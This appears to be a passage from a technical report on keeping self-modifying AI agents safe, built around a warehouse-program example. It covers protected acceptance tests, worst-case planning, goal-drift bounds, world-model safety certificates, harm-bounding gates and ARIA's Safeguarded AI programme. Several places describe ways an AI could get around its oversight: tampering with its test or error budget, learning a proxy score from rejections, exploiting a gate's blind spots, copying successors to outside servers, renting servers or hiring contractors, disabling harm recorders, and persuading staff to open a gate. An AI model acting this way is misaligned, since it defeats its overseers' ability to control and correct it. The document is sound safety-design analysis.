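Wu and colleagues put the test in a layer that the program can't edit. This layer contains the evaluator, the access controls for the test data, the statistical procedure and the record of the remaining error budget. The record needs as much protection as the rest because, if the program could reset it after every failure, each useless proposal would get a new 2.5 percent chance of approval. After 100 resets, the probability of at least one bad approval could reach 92 percent.

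The program may have an incentive to tamper with the test even if its goal never changes. Suppose it predicts with high confidence that a rejected rewrite would ship more orders. Weakening the test would then serve its present goal, so preserving that goal doesn't prevent tampering. Wang and colleagues describe the same incentive to weaken their Two-Gate rule. They suggest making the rule unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the rule to preserve the limit on complexity. The last option requires a further check on those changes, and they don't claim to have solved this regress.

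Moser and colleagues note that a proposer can learn to predict even a protected test from its approvals and rejections alone, and more easily from a reviewer's comments. Under an error budget, this does no harm as long as the test measures the true objective on fresh cases, because the theorem allows proposals to depend on past results. If the score is only a substitute for the objective, every rejection helps the proposer find changes that raise the score without serving the objective.

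The designers will eventually want to replace the test, perhaps because the program has outgrown it. The old test can't justify its replacement, since it compares versions of the warehouse program by their scores on orders, not tests. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for any change to the protected layer, and the errors already risked still count against the budget.

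## Does planning for the worst case keep goals stable?

Planning for the worst case protects an agent against errors in its world model, but it can give the agent a reason to constrain its successors or even to change their goals. The method comes from robust control, a branch of engineering. An autopilot designer doesn't know how hard the wind will blow, so they choose a maximum wind speed and design a controller that keeps the aircraft steady in any wind below it.

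### Choosing the policy with the best worst case

A Markov decision process describes a series of decisions in which the present state and the chosen action fix the probability of each possible next state. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent considers a whole set of such probabilities, 𝒫, without assigning odds to its members. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the agent's problem as

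max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ],

where R(π, P) is the expected total reward of policy π if the probabilities P are correct. The agent works out the worst result of each policy over the set, then picks the policy whose worst result is best.

The set of possible models can be estimated from data. Suppose the truck from the port was late on 10 of the last 100 mornings. A 95 percent confidence interval for its true late rate runs from about 5 to 18 percent. The new dispatch rule gets out 950 orders when the truck is punctual and 700 when it is late, so at worst it averages 950 − 0.18 × 250 = 905. The current rule gets out 900, so the warehouse program adopts the new one. Grand-Clément notes that a policy chosen this way is at least as likely to achieve its worst-case value or better as the set is to contain the true model, so the probability here is at least 95 percent.

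When data are scarce, caution can make the program reject a better rule. If the program had seen only ten mornings and one late truck, the interval would extend up to about 45 percent, and the new rule's worst average would be about 838 orders. The program would then keep the current rule. If the true rate is 10 percent, that choice would lose it 25 orders a day.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) measures both the benefit and the drawback of planning for the worst case. Its agents chose repeatedly between an option that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and another that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the first option also had a small chance of losing 1,000. One agent planned for the worse of the two kinds of world, and the others used ordinary Bayesian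 probabilities. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than the best policy for its world would get.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Worst-case | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Worst-case planning did as well in the dangerous worlds as planning with correct odds, and far better than planning with badly wrong odds. In the mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's.

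### Why a cautious agent may distrust its successor

A worst-case agent that chooses its whole policy at the start and then follows it has no reason to change its goal. Everitt and colleagues showed that every self-modifying policy has a counterpart that makes only outward moves and produces the same events with the same probabilities. If modification-independence holds in every model in the set, the two policies have the same worst case, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting its goal. But most agents decide again as they learn more, and a worst-case agent may then prefer a different policy from the one it first chose.

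Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. The agent wins $90 if it is. Otherwise, the agent bets on black or red and wins $90 if the bet is correct. The table gives the expected winnings for three of the possible urns and the worst case over all of them.

| Black and yellow balls | Before the draw: plan to bet on black | Before the draw: plan to bet on red | After "not yellow": black | After "not yellow": red |
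|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 black, 0 yellow | $60 | $30 | $60 | $30 |
| 30 black, 30 yellow | $60 | $60 | $45 | $45 |
| 0 black, 60 yellow | $60 | $90 | $0 | $90 |
| Worst case | $60 | $30 | $0 | $30 |

Before the draw, the agent prefers the plan to bet on black, which wins on 60 of the 90 balls whatever the proportions. But if it learns that the ball is not yellow and updates its probabilities for each possible urn by Bayes' rule, it bets on red, because there may be no black balls.

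The two decisions have different worst cases. Before the draw, an urn without black balls doesn't hurt the plan to bet on black, because its 60 yellow balls also win. Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, it stops counting those winnings, and an urn without black balls becomes the worst case.

The successor that hears "not yellow" has the same goal and models as its predecessor, but the predecessor would still pay up to $30 to make it bet on black. It could do this by giving the successor a new goal that values betting on black for its own sake. Worst-case planning can therefore give an agent a reason to change its goal even if nobody else can read its code. The agent would also pay up to $30 to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only agents that maximise expected utility.

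The same thing can happen without an urn. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, the warehouse program is equally likely to start work at the north or the south dock. The north dock earns 1 − p, where p is the unknown probability of rain. At the south dock, the program can earn 0 for certain or accept a job worth 2p − 1. Its best plan in advance is to accept that job half the time, because it then expects ½[(1 − p) + ½(2p − 1)] = ¼ whatever p is. But once it is at the south dock, it considers only the worst case for the job, where p is 0 and the job loses 1, so it refuses. If it always refuses, its worst-case expected earnings, calculated in advance, fall from ¼ to 0.

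### Consistency by assuming the worst at every step

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, prove that a worst-case agent agrees with its later selves exactly when its set of models is rectangular and it updates every model by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if taking the first-step probabilities from one model and the later probabilities from others always gives another model in the set. The agent can then find the worst case one step at a time:

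V(now) = min over m of E[u + γV(next)],

where m ranges over the probabilities allowed for the next step alone. In a robust Markov decision process, rectangularity means that the probabilities in one state place no restriction on those in another. Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui, whom *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites for the robust model, used a condition of this kind in 2005 to solve such problems by working backwards from the future.

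The set of possible urns isn't rectangular. One urn contains no yellow balls, so the probability of "not yellow" is 1. Another contains no black balls, so a ball that isn't yellow must be red. Combining these two facts gives an urn with 90 red balls, which the agent knows can't exist. If the agent adds this urn and the other missing combinations to its set, the plan to bet on black is worth $0 at worst and the plan to bet on red $30. The agent now prefers red both before and after the news, so it trusts its successor. But it has given up a plan worth $60 for one that guarantees only $30. Epstein and Schneider discuss a similar urn and acknowledge that restoring consistency reverses the agent's original preference.

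They argue that rectangular sets are natural in many other settings, such as a process whose odds may vary within fixed limits at every step. The tape supplier fits if it can set a new price each day regardless of the last one. A conveyor belt with a single unknown jam rate does not fit, because a rectangular set would allow the belt to jam at 5 percent in one state and 1 percent in another, depending on which rate did more damage in each.

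Planning for the worst case when the odds can change at every step can also prevent learning. In another test by Aryal and colleagues, one option gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities can change at each step. The worst-case agent always takes the second option, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4, and never switches even if the first keeps giving more. This is sensible if an opponent may be baiting the agent, but otherwise the agent can lose a lot of reward by not switching.

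Designers have looked for sets that make the agent less cautious but are still easy to plan with. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves that, in general, only rectangular sets let an agent solve the problem step by step. Some other sets work if rewards don't depend on the next state, but each can then be replaced by a rectangular set without changing any policy's worst case. Without such structure, even finding the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

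### Remembering what can no longer happen

An agent can also keep the original set of urns and change how it learns. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) describes rules that update only some of the models, chosen so that the earlier plan remains the best. After hearing "not yellow", the agent could keep only the urns with at least 30 black balls. Black then has at least an even chance, so the agent sticks to its plan. If yellow had paid nothing, the agent would have planned to bet on red, and it could keep only the urns with at most 30 black balls. Its beliefs after the news therefore depend on what yellow would have paid, even though it can no longer win that prize.

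According to *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020), agents that dislike unknown odds generally have to give up either dynamic consistency (agreement with earlier plans) or consequentialism (the principle that only what can still happen should affect a choice). Hill (2020) replies that the usual definition of dynamic consistency is mistaken and that a better one removes the conflict. For an agent that builds successors, giving up consequentialism may do less damage, but each successor must then inherit a record of the problem its predecessor faced.

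Economists Hansen and Sargent proposed a compromise based on robust control. Their agent considers every model within a certain distance of a reference model. As it learns, it resets this distance so that its chosen plan still looks best. Epstein and Schneider show that the agent will carry out that plan but may be inconsistent when it compares two other plans. This inconsistency could matter if a hardware fault pushes the agent off its plan.

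Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with a collaborator who writes as Diffractor, uses a single number for each model to keep the record. As Diffractor and Kosoy (2020) explain in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, an agent has to keep track of the value it expected from events that didn't happen. When it learns that some events are impossible, it stops considering them but adds the reward it expected from them to an offset, b. For a model with probabilities μ, the update after evidence L is

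b becomes b + (the expected reward, under μ, from outcomes that L rules out).

The agent doesn't rescale each model separately after the news, as Bayes' rule would. In an urn with k black balls, it expected 60 − k dollars from yellow. After "not yellow", black is worth k dollars on the original scale and red is worth 30. With the offset, the totals are

- black: (60 − k) + k = 60
- red: (60 − k) + 30 = 90 − k, which is 30 at worst.

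The successor bets on black, as its predecessor wanted, and the set doesn't need an impossible urn. A final rescaling applies to the whole set, so it doesn't change the ranking.

This resembles the updateless agent that pays Omega because it would have committed to paying. Diffractor and Kosoy extend the method to predictors by imagining one environment for each policy the predictor might expect. If the agent departs from that policy, the environment gives it an enormous reward. The worst case never includes a wrong prediction, so the agent plans as if the predictor were always right. In a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and $10 at stake in the closed one, Aryal and colleagues' agent correctly took only the closed box whenever the predictor was more than 55 percent accurate.

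### Learning a limit instead of a full model

Infra-Bayesian agents can learn even if none of their models describes the world completely. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) treat each hypothesis as a limit on what the world may do, such as "whatever else happens, the truck is late with a probability of at most 25 percent". This hypothesis can be true even if the agent has no model of why trucks are late. Within that limit, the world may respond to the agent's past actions in any way.

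Appel and Kosoy define regret as the gap between the agent's rewards and the best worst-case reward that a true hypothesis would guarantee. For problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, they prove that total regret after T episodes grows no faster than about H√(S³AT), so running a hundred times as many episodes cuts the bound on average regret per episode to a tenth. If several hypotheses are true, the agent eventually does at least about as well as the most favourable one guarantees. For example, it may be certain at the start only that the late rate is below 50 percent. If the program's list also includes a limit of 20 percent, and that limit is true, the program learns to benefit from it.

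This weakens realizability considerably, because the agent's list only has to include one true and useful limit. But it must include one, and the agent must be able to keep making similar decisions. A warehouse program that approves a disastrous rewrite in its third week may never reach the later weeks when its average would improve. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also too slow for practical use, and they leave open whether a fast one with a comparable guarantee exists. Aryal and colleagues' program handles only problems in which each decision is independent of the others.

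### Goal drift as a disturbance

Robust control can also address goals that change by accident. Let x be the distance between an agent's present goal and its original one, on a scale where 1 means that the goal is effectively lost. Suppose each step corrects a tenth of the existing drift, and new errors add at most 0.01. Then

x(t + 1) ≤ 0.9x(t) + 0.01.

Starting from zero, the largest possible drift is 0.01 after one step, 0.019 after two and about 0.065 after ten. It never exceeds 0.1, because at that distance each correction removes 0.01, which is the most that errors can add in one step. Without correction, the drift could reach 1 in 100 steps.

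If each step keeps a fraction a of the drift and adds at most w, the limit on total drift is w/(1 − a). This limit doesn't grow with time, but it depends heavily on how much drift each step corrects. With w = 0.01, keeping 0.99 of the drift at each step instead of 0.9 raises the limit from 0.1 to 1, which makes the guarantee useless.

The correction also needs a reliable copy of the original goal to aim for. Goertzel (2024) doubts that designers can keep any part of an advanced system unchangeable, since the system might get around the fixed part, or persuade or bribe someone to alter it. Goertzel's *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* proposes giving the system a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change. If G(t) is the goal at time t and d measures the distance between goals, the metagoal asks for

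d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t − N)), with c below 1.

Each change must therefore be smaller than the last. If the first change is 0.05 and c is 0.9, the changes can add up to 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5. The rule doesn't limit the first change or pull the goal back to where it started.

Disturbances make this weakness worse. Goertzel expects random influences to keep the changes small but above zero. Suppose these influences can add 0.01 to whatever change the rule allows. The permitted change per step then rises towards 0.1. If every change goes in the same direction, these small changes can move the goal more than 1 from the original in 18 steps.

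Goertzel also argues informally that the metagoal would make the whole system's behaviour a contraction on average. Two copies that start with different goals would become more alike over time, and any starting point would lead to the same long-run pattern of behaviour. This would make the system stable, but its original goal would have no lasting influence. A system that started with the goal of shipping orders would end up with the same pattern as one that started with the goal of saving electricity. Contraction preserves the designers' goal only if every starting point leads to that goal, as in the example with a reliable copy.

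Goertzel sketches these arguments rather than proving them, and looks for ways to make stability more likely, not to guarantee it. Goertzel's list of possible failures includes too little effort going to the metagoal, noise overwhelming it, rare catastrophes, and self-modifications that gradually bypass it. In some versions, the system can revise the metagoal and even the measure of distance, using the old measure to judge the new one. In another, the system aims for a chosen amount of goal change instead of none, which may suit designers who expect to have made mistakes.

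### When errors have no upper limit

Random errors may be small on average without having a fixed maximum. Control engineers can then use a barrier function, B, which assigns a number to every state of the system. It is never negative, and it is at least 1 wherever the system has failed. If B rises by at most c per step on average, then

probability of failure within T steps ≤ B(start) + cT.

This follows from adding c to B for each remaining step. The total starts at B(start) + cT and never rises on average. A nonnegative quantity that never rises on average reaches 1 with probability at most its starting value. The betting test for rewrites relies on the same fact.

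For the goal-drift example, let the sign of x now show the direction of the drift, and let the errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. Take B = x². After a step that keeps 0.9 of the drift, the average of B is 0.81x² + 0.0001, so it rises by at most c = 0.0001. If the drift starts at zero, the probability that it reaches 1 in either direction is at most 1 percent within 100 steps and 10 percent within 1,000. At 10,000 steps the bound is 100 percent, so it no longer guarantees anything.

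This barrier is a crude choice, because it gives the same c with or without the correction. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the corrected drift usually stays within 0.05, and a better barrier would give a much lower bound. But no barrier can give a useful bound over an unlimited number of steps, because a normally distributed error always has some chance of pushing the drift past 1 in a single step, and eventually one will.

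The bound stops growing only if c is 0. If no error exceeds 0.01, designers can make c 0 by setting B to 0 for drift of up to 0.1 and to 1 for larger drift. Drift that starts within 0.1 stays there, so B never rises and the probability of failure is 0. A permanent guarantee therefore depends on a hard limit on the errors.

### Who sets the limit?

Past data can justify a limit only if the process that produced them continues. The 95 percent guarantee for the dispatch rule assumes that the truck had the same chance of being late on each of the 100 recorded mornings, and that this chance won't change. A port strike could make the truck late every day, and the new rule would then dispatch 700 orders instead of the guaranteed 905.

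The designers could add strikes to the set, then floods, fires and anything else they think of. But if the set includes a disaster that closes the warehouse whatever the program does, every policy has a worst case of zero orders, and the program has no basis for choosing between them. A useful set therefore has to leave some events out, and in an open world the records may not include the event that turns out to matter.

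Physical and legal limits can be more reliable than past frequencies. A robot can't exceed the speed its motor allows, and an enforceable contract could cap the price of tape at $3 a roll. The program can then plan for $3 without knowing how the supplier thinks or whether the supplier has read the program's code.

Such a limit is harder to find for errors in a goal, because a small change to a program can have a large effect. Reversing one sign can turn a program that maximises on-time orders into one that minimises them. An acceptance test could reject any rewrite that moves the goal by more than 0.01, but someone has to decide how to measure that distance. If the test compares the old and new goals on last year's orders, it will measure a distance of zero even if the goals differ for a kind of order the warehouse has never received.

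## What does a safety certificate based on a world model guarantee?

A safety certificate based on a world model guarantees that a system is unlikely to cause a specified kind of harm if the model describes the world correctly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to produce such guarantees, just as makers of aircraft and medical devices must meet very strict safety standards.

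### Model, specification and verifier

In their framework, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks the system against the specification and produces evidence that others can audit. In the warehouse, the specification might be that no robot injures anyone this year. If π is the program's policy, M the set of models and ε the highest acceptable risk, a typical certificate establishes that

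Pₘ(π violates the specification) ≤ ε for every model m in M.

The specification can also compare the system with inaction. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives an example with a limit (ε) of 1 in 10,000 on the probability that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. A warehouse program could meet this standard and still fail to warn anyone about a roof that was going to collapse anyway.

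Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on eleven levels. Ordinary tests are near the bottom because they can miss a failure that nobody thought to look for. Only the top three levels give strong guarantees. At the lowest of these, we know how much of the system's possible behaviour the verifier has covered in a finite time. The next gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, and the highest adds a proof of that bound that is short enough for people to read. An untrusted AI can search for the proof, since a program of a few hundred lines can check it.

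But the probability that the model is wrong can matter much more than ε. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most η at each step. A policy that provably satisfies the specification under this model will satisfy it in the real world for n steps with probability at least (1 − η)ⁿ. Suppose each hour there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that the warehouse program's model leaves out. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the guarantee falls to 0.9999⁸⁷⁶⁰, or about 42 percent. The real probability of a safe year may be much higher, because most such events injure nobody, but the proof can't establish that.

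### Six grades of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building the model by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data and code | A program trained on old delivery records |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts where robots will go |
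| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models written by people | A learned model that must give enough weight to the engineers' own account of belt jams |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, fully audited by experts | A model in which engineers have checked every listed cause of a jam |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | Braking distances derived from mechanics |
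| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the program never sends a speed command above 2 metres per second |

A sound abstraction leaves out detail without excluding anything that the underlying laws allow. Level 5 avoids model error altogether, but it makes it hard to prove much about what happens outside the program. For example, a limit on speed commands doesn't establish that nobody gets hurt. One system can combine several levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker model of its customers.

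The formal definition allows for both known probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. Given a state and an action, the model returns a set of probability distributions over the next state, and the certificate must hold for all of them, as in worst-case planning. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for modelling people, such as the tape supplier.

ARIA's plan also calls for a single framework that handles both kinds of uncertainty. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which explains an earlier version of the plan, proposes infra-Bayesianism for this purpose. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists a theory project led by Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism.

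### Does the certificate cover a successor?

A certificate covers a successor only if the proof accounts for the successor's behaviour. Formally, the certificate applies to one policy, π. If the warehouse program installs a different policy on Tuesday night, a proof about what π does on Wednesday no longer describes the running program.

The framework requires the world model to include all potential future effects of the system that bear on the specification. Building a successor is one such effect. A designer could therefore treat the program's code as part of the world and prove that π is safe even with the consequences of its rewrites included. But this proof would need a bound on what an unknown and possibly more capable successor will do, which is again the problem of successor trust.

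The specification could instead forbid any successor from controlling robots until it has its own certificate. An independent gate, which the program can't edit, would check the certificate's proof. This avoids the Löbian obstacle because the program never has to prove that its successors' proofs are sound. The designers rely on the gate's proof checker, and each certificate only has to cover a successor's behaviour until the next one takes over. The obstacle returns if the program is allowed to replace the checker with an equally strong one.

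What the certificate guarantees depends heavily on how the rule is worded. If the specification bans new code on the warehouse computers, the program could still rent a server elsewhere, hire a contractor to write a dispatcher, or email a supplier a script. A ban on all harm the program causes, directly or indirectly, would cover these cases, but the verifier would have to model every one of them. Hudson's corrigibility theorem for successors has a similar weakness, because it assumes a known list of the actions that create successors.

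Risk can also accumulate across generations. Suppose each successor has a certificate limiting its risk of injuring anyone to 1 in 10,000 over a year, and the program installs a new successor every night. All of a successor's permitted risk might fall on its first day, so together the certificates only limit the year's risk to 365 in 10,000, or 3.65 percent. The designers can fix this by limiting each day's risk to 1/365 of the original 1 in 10,000, however often the program changes. Each certificate must also cover every state the warehouse might be in when the successor takes over. For example, a proof that assumes the robots are parked doesn't cover a successor that takes over while they are moving.

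### Which changes need a new proof

A certificate can remain valid after a change, because its proof may cover a whole class of programs or may have assumed conditions worse than the real ones.

| Change | Does the old certificate still apply? |
|---|---|
| The program learns from new data | Yes, if the proof covered the policy together with its learning |
| The program installs a new route planner | Only if the proof covers every planner, for example because a separate device limits the robots' speed |
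| New measurements rule out some models in the set | Yes, because the proof already covers those that remain |
| Engineers discover a cause of accidents that the model leaves out | No, even if the program hasn't changed |
| Regulators lower the acceptable risk | Only if the proven risk is already below the new limit |

Dividing a proof into parts can reduce the checking needed after an update. If the proof relies on the planner only to send routes in a certain format, engineers can replace the planner and check only that the new one uses that format. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of ARIA's plan, Ammann proposes storing models and proofs in a database that checks additions without rechecking everything already there. Ammann also points out that people who rely on a proof they didn't produce need good reason to believe that it applies to the system in question. If a program rewrites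 itself every night, for example, someone has to confirm each morning that the running version is the certified one.

### Certifying the agent or checking each output

A certificate for the agent covers everything the agent might do under the model, and engineers can complete it before the agent starts work. The alternative is to check each output before it takes effect. In the warehouse, a gate could check every proposed robot movement and block any it can't prove safe. Dalrymple and colleagues include both methods in their framework.

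Checking outputs suits self-modifying systems because it doesn't matter which version of the program proposed a movement. A successor needs no new proof as long as all its outputs go through the gate. But the gate has to keep up with the robots, and small risks add up. If the gate accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk of an accident for each order, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident in a day of 900 orders is about 8.6 percent. The gate therefore needs a limit on total risk as well as on the risk of each movement.

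The gate can also be misled by a proposer that has information the gate lacks, like the checker in the coin example. Suppose one pallet in 10,000 has a hidden crack and will collapse if a robot stacks it five high. The gate can't detect cracks, so it calculates a 1 in 10,000 risk for any such stack. A successor with a better camera might propose tall stacks only for cracked pallets, and every stack the gate approved would fall. To prevent this, the designers can require proof that a stack is safe whether or not the pallet is cracked. The gate will then reject all tall stacks unless it also gets a camera that can detect cracks.

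Installing a successor can be an output. The gate can approve it with little information about the successor if the successor would act only through the gate, but if the successor would run somewhere else, the gate has to forecast everything it might do there.

### A bound on harm from cautious theories

The designers may not know which world model to give the gate. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a gate that uses many theories of the world and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Averaging the theories' forecasts can hide a danger that only an improbable theory predicts, so the gate uses the most pessimistic forecast among the theories that are still plausible.

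Suppose the warehouse program proposes moving heavy stock to an upper floor, and the gate uses four theories about the floor, which started with equal probabilities.

| Theory | Probability now | Chance of a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.2% |
| C | 8% | 3% |
| D | 2% | 50% |

The average forecast is a 1.4 percent chance of collapse. The gate ranks the theories from most to least probable and counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. With α at 0.05, the gate keeps A, B and C but drops D, so its estimate of the risk is 3 percent.

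The guarantee requires

α < δ × (the true theory's starting probability),

where δ is the acceptable probability that the bound ever fails. Here each theory started at 25 percent. If δ is 5 percent, α must be below 0.0125. The gate then has to keep theory D, and its estimate rises to 50 percent.

The proof uses the fact that, when the data come from the true theory, the inverse of that theory's probability never rises on average. By the same result that supports the betting test for rewrites, the chance that the theory's probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If it never falls that low, it stays above α, so the gate keeps the true theory. The highest risk forecast by any theory the gate keeps is then at least the true risk at every step, even if the agent's own actions affect the data.

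If the data are independent draws from an unchanging source, the gate can use a simpler rule. It multiplies each theory's probability by its forecast of harm and uses the forecast of the theory with the highest product, here D. Bengio and colleagues prove that this forecast is eventually at least as high as the true risk, but the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed.

Both results assume that the true theory has a starting probability above zero. Suppose the floor will collapse only if many robots cross it in step, but all four theories predict collapse from weight alone. The true theory then has a starting probability of zero, so no positive α meets the condition, and the gate's estimate could be far too low. Adding more theories helps only if one of them is true, and if its starting probability is tiny, α must be tiny too. The gate may then keep so many alarming theories that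 it blocks almost every action. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether a version could work with partial explanations, which wouldn't require any single theory to be completely correct. Appel and Kosoy's results use hypotheses of this kind, but they bound regret rather than the risk of each action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game with ten options and up to 25 moves. Each option gave random rewards, but any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. With α close to 0, the gate rejected nearly every move, which prevented most explosions but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected a move, and explosions were frequent. Middle values worked about as well as averaging the theories. At high values of α, the gate also usually underestimated the risk of moves that had a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion.

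The data about harm can be unreliable too. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the system records harm. Both fit the data equally well until somebody disables the recorder, after which the second fits better. The gate could then learn to ignore unrecorded harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest preventing the first act of tampering. Until that happens, a sufficiently cautious gate will very probably keep both theories, and it can block the tampering if the first theory counts tampering as harmful.

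Such a gate would require a fast way to estimate the theories' probabilities. Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to do this, and they list the networks' errors as an open problem. An agent might learn to propose the actions whose risk the network underestimates.

### When the model fails during operation

A system can watch for signs that its world model is wrong and switch to a safer mode when it finds them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such a monitor, and a trustworthy backup controller for systems that can't simply switch off. In their example of a self-driving car, the backup has to meet fewer safety requirements and relies on weaker assumptions about the road.

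In Dalrymple's plan, the safety proof includes the backup. Before each action, a verifier must show that the backup could very likely still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the verifier fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over, since the previous check established that it could recover from the current state. Engineers can prove the whole design safe by induction because the system starts in a recoverable state and each approved action leads to another recoverable state.

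The backup's model also has to be right. Suppose robots travel at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared on a dry floor, so they stop within 1 metre. On a wet floor they brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared, so they need 4 metres. If the verifier assumes a dry floor, it may approve a movement that leaves a gap of 1.5 metres, which is too short for the backup to prevent a collision on a wet floor. A verifier that allows for wet floors and checks once a second needs a gap of 6 metres, including the 2 metres a robot travels between checks. The larger gap would make the warehouse safer but leave room for fewer robots.

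Some failures take much longer to detect than a wet floor. Suppose the truck's late rate rises from 10 to 40 percent. A monitor could apply the betting test to the old rate, multiplying its stake by 4 on late mornings and by 2/3 on punctual ones. If it raises the alarm when the stake has grown a hundredfold, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent. Detecting the change takes about 15 mornings on average. The new dispatch rule loses 50 orders a day at that late rate, so the warehouse loses about 750 orders before the alarm. It can survive that loss. But if nobody included gas leaks in the model, the first sign of one may be an explosion, and a monitor that learns only from accidents can't prevent the first accident.

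Sometimes there is no safe state to fall back on. If the warehouse stores medicines that robots must keep moving between cold rooms, stopping the robots could harm patients. The proof by induction then can't start, because the system is never in a state from which the backup could recover. The designers would need to create a fallback, such as a crew that can move the medicines by hand, or accept a weaker guarantee. A backup also can't undo everything. If the program has already copied a successor to outside servers, shutting down the warehouse won't stop the successor. The specification should therefore forbid rewrites that disable the monitor or backup, and successors that the backup can't stop.

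Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest giving certificates an expiry date. A system might be allowed to run for a week, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. Verifying a system's behaviour over a week is easier than verifying it over ten years, and the designers can compare the model with new data at each renewal. Without that comparison, any error in the model would persist from one renewal to the next.

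### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aimed to turn these ideas into working systems. Under the original plan of early 2024, people and AI systems would build world models and specifications together, and a "gatekeeper" would let an AI operate only with a verified certificate. The plan had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce certifiable systems, and demonstrations in areas such as electricity grids and supply chains. By April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were working on the third part. In one project on pharmaceutical supply chains, researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes.

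In November 2025 ARIA stopped the machine-learning part shortly before applications for its main phase closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI capabilities had advanced faster than expected. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable, because general AI models would probably develop many of the same abilities anyway. Dalrymple had thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team. ARIA decided to expand the tools instead, and said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged.

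ARIA later cancelled a planned call for further demonstrations in physical settings and explained why on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. The demonstrations were meant to show a safer way to release powerful AI than giving the public general access through chat. That plan depended on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA now considers that possibility disproved. Existing projects could continue to their scheduled end.

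Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, gives two reasons for the overall change in the May 2026 plan. One is the faster progress of AI, which led ARIA to move £18 million from machine learning to the tools. The other is that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Neither reason implies that world models had failed, and the new plan still includes them, along with both kinds of uncertainty. The programme aims to return to physical systems as the tools improve. But because the call was cancelled, it has not yet carried out its original test of certified AI in physical settings at full scale.

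The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), describes eight-week cycles. Teams build and verify a component for six weeks, an independent group attacks it for a week, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The attacks are necessary because a proof can be valid even when the specification is incomplete, a possible attack has been left out, or an assumption about the underlying hardware is false.

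This work could still help with self-modification, though it no longer starts with models of warehouses or power grids. A gate protects against a bad successor only if the successor can't get around it, and verified containment software would make that assumption more likely to hold. The software wouldn't stop a program from persuading an employee to open the gate, because ARIA's call excludes attacks that manipulate people.

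## How far does formal verification hold outside the model?

Formal verification proves that a mathematical description of a program or machine has a stated property. It doesn't prove that the description fits the real program or machine. To conclude anything about an actual warehouse, the designers need an argument with two premises:

1. In every system that fits description D, no robot injures anyone.
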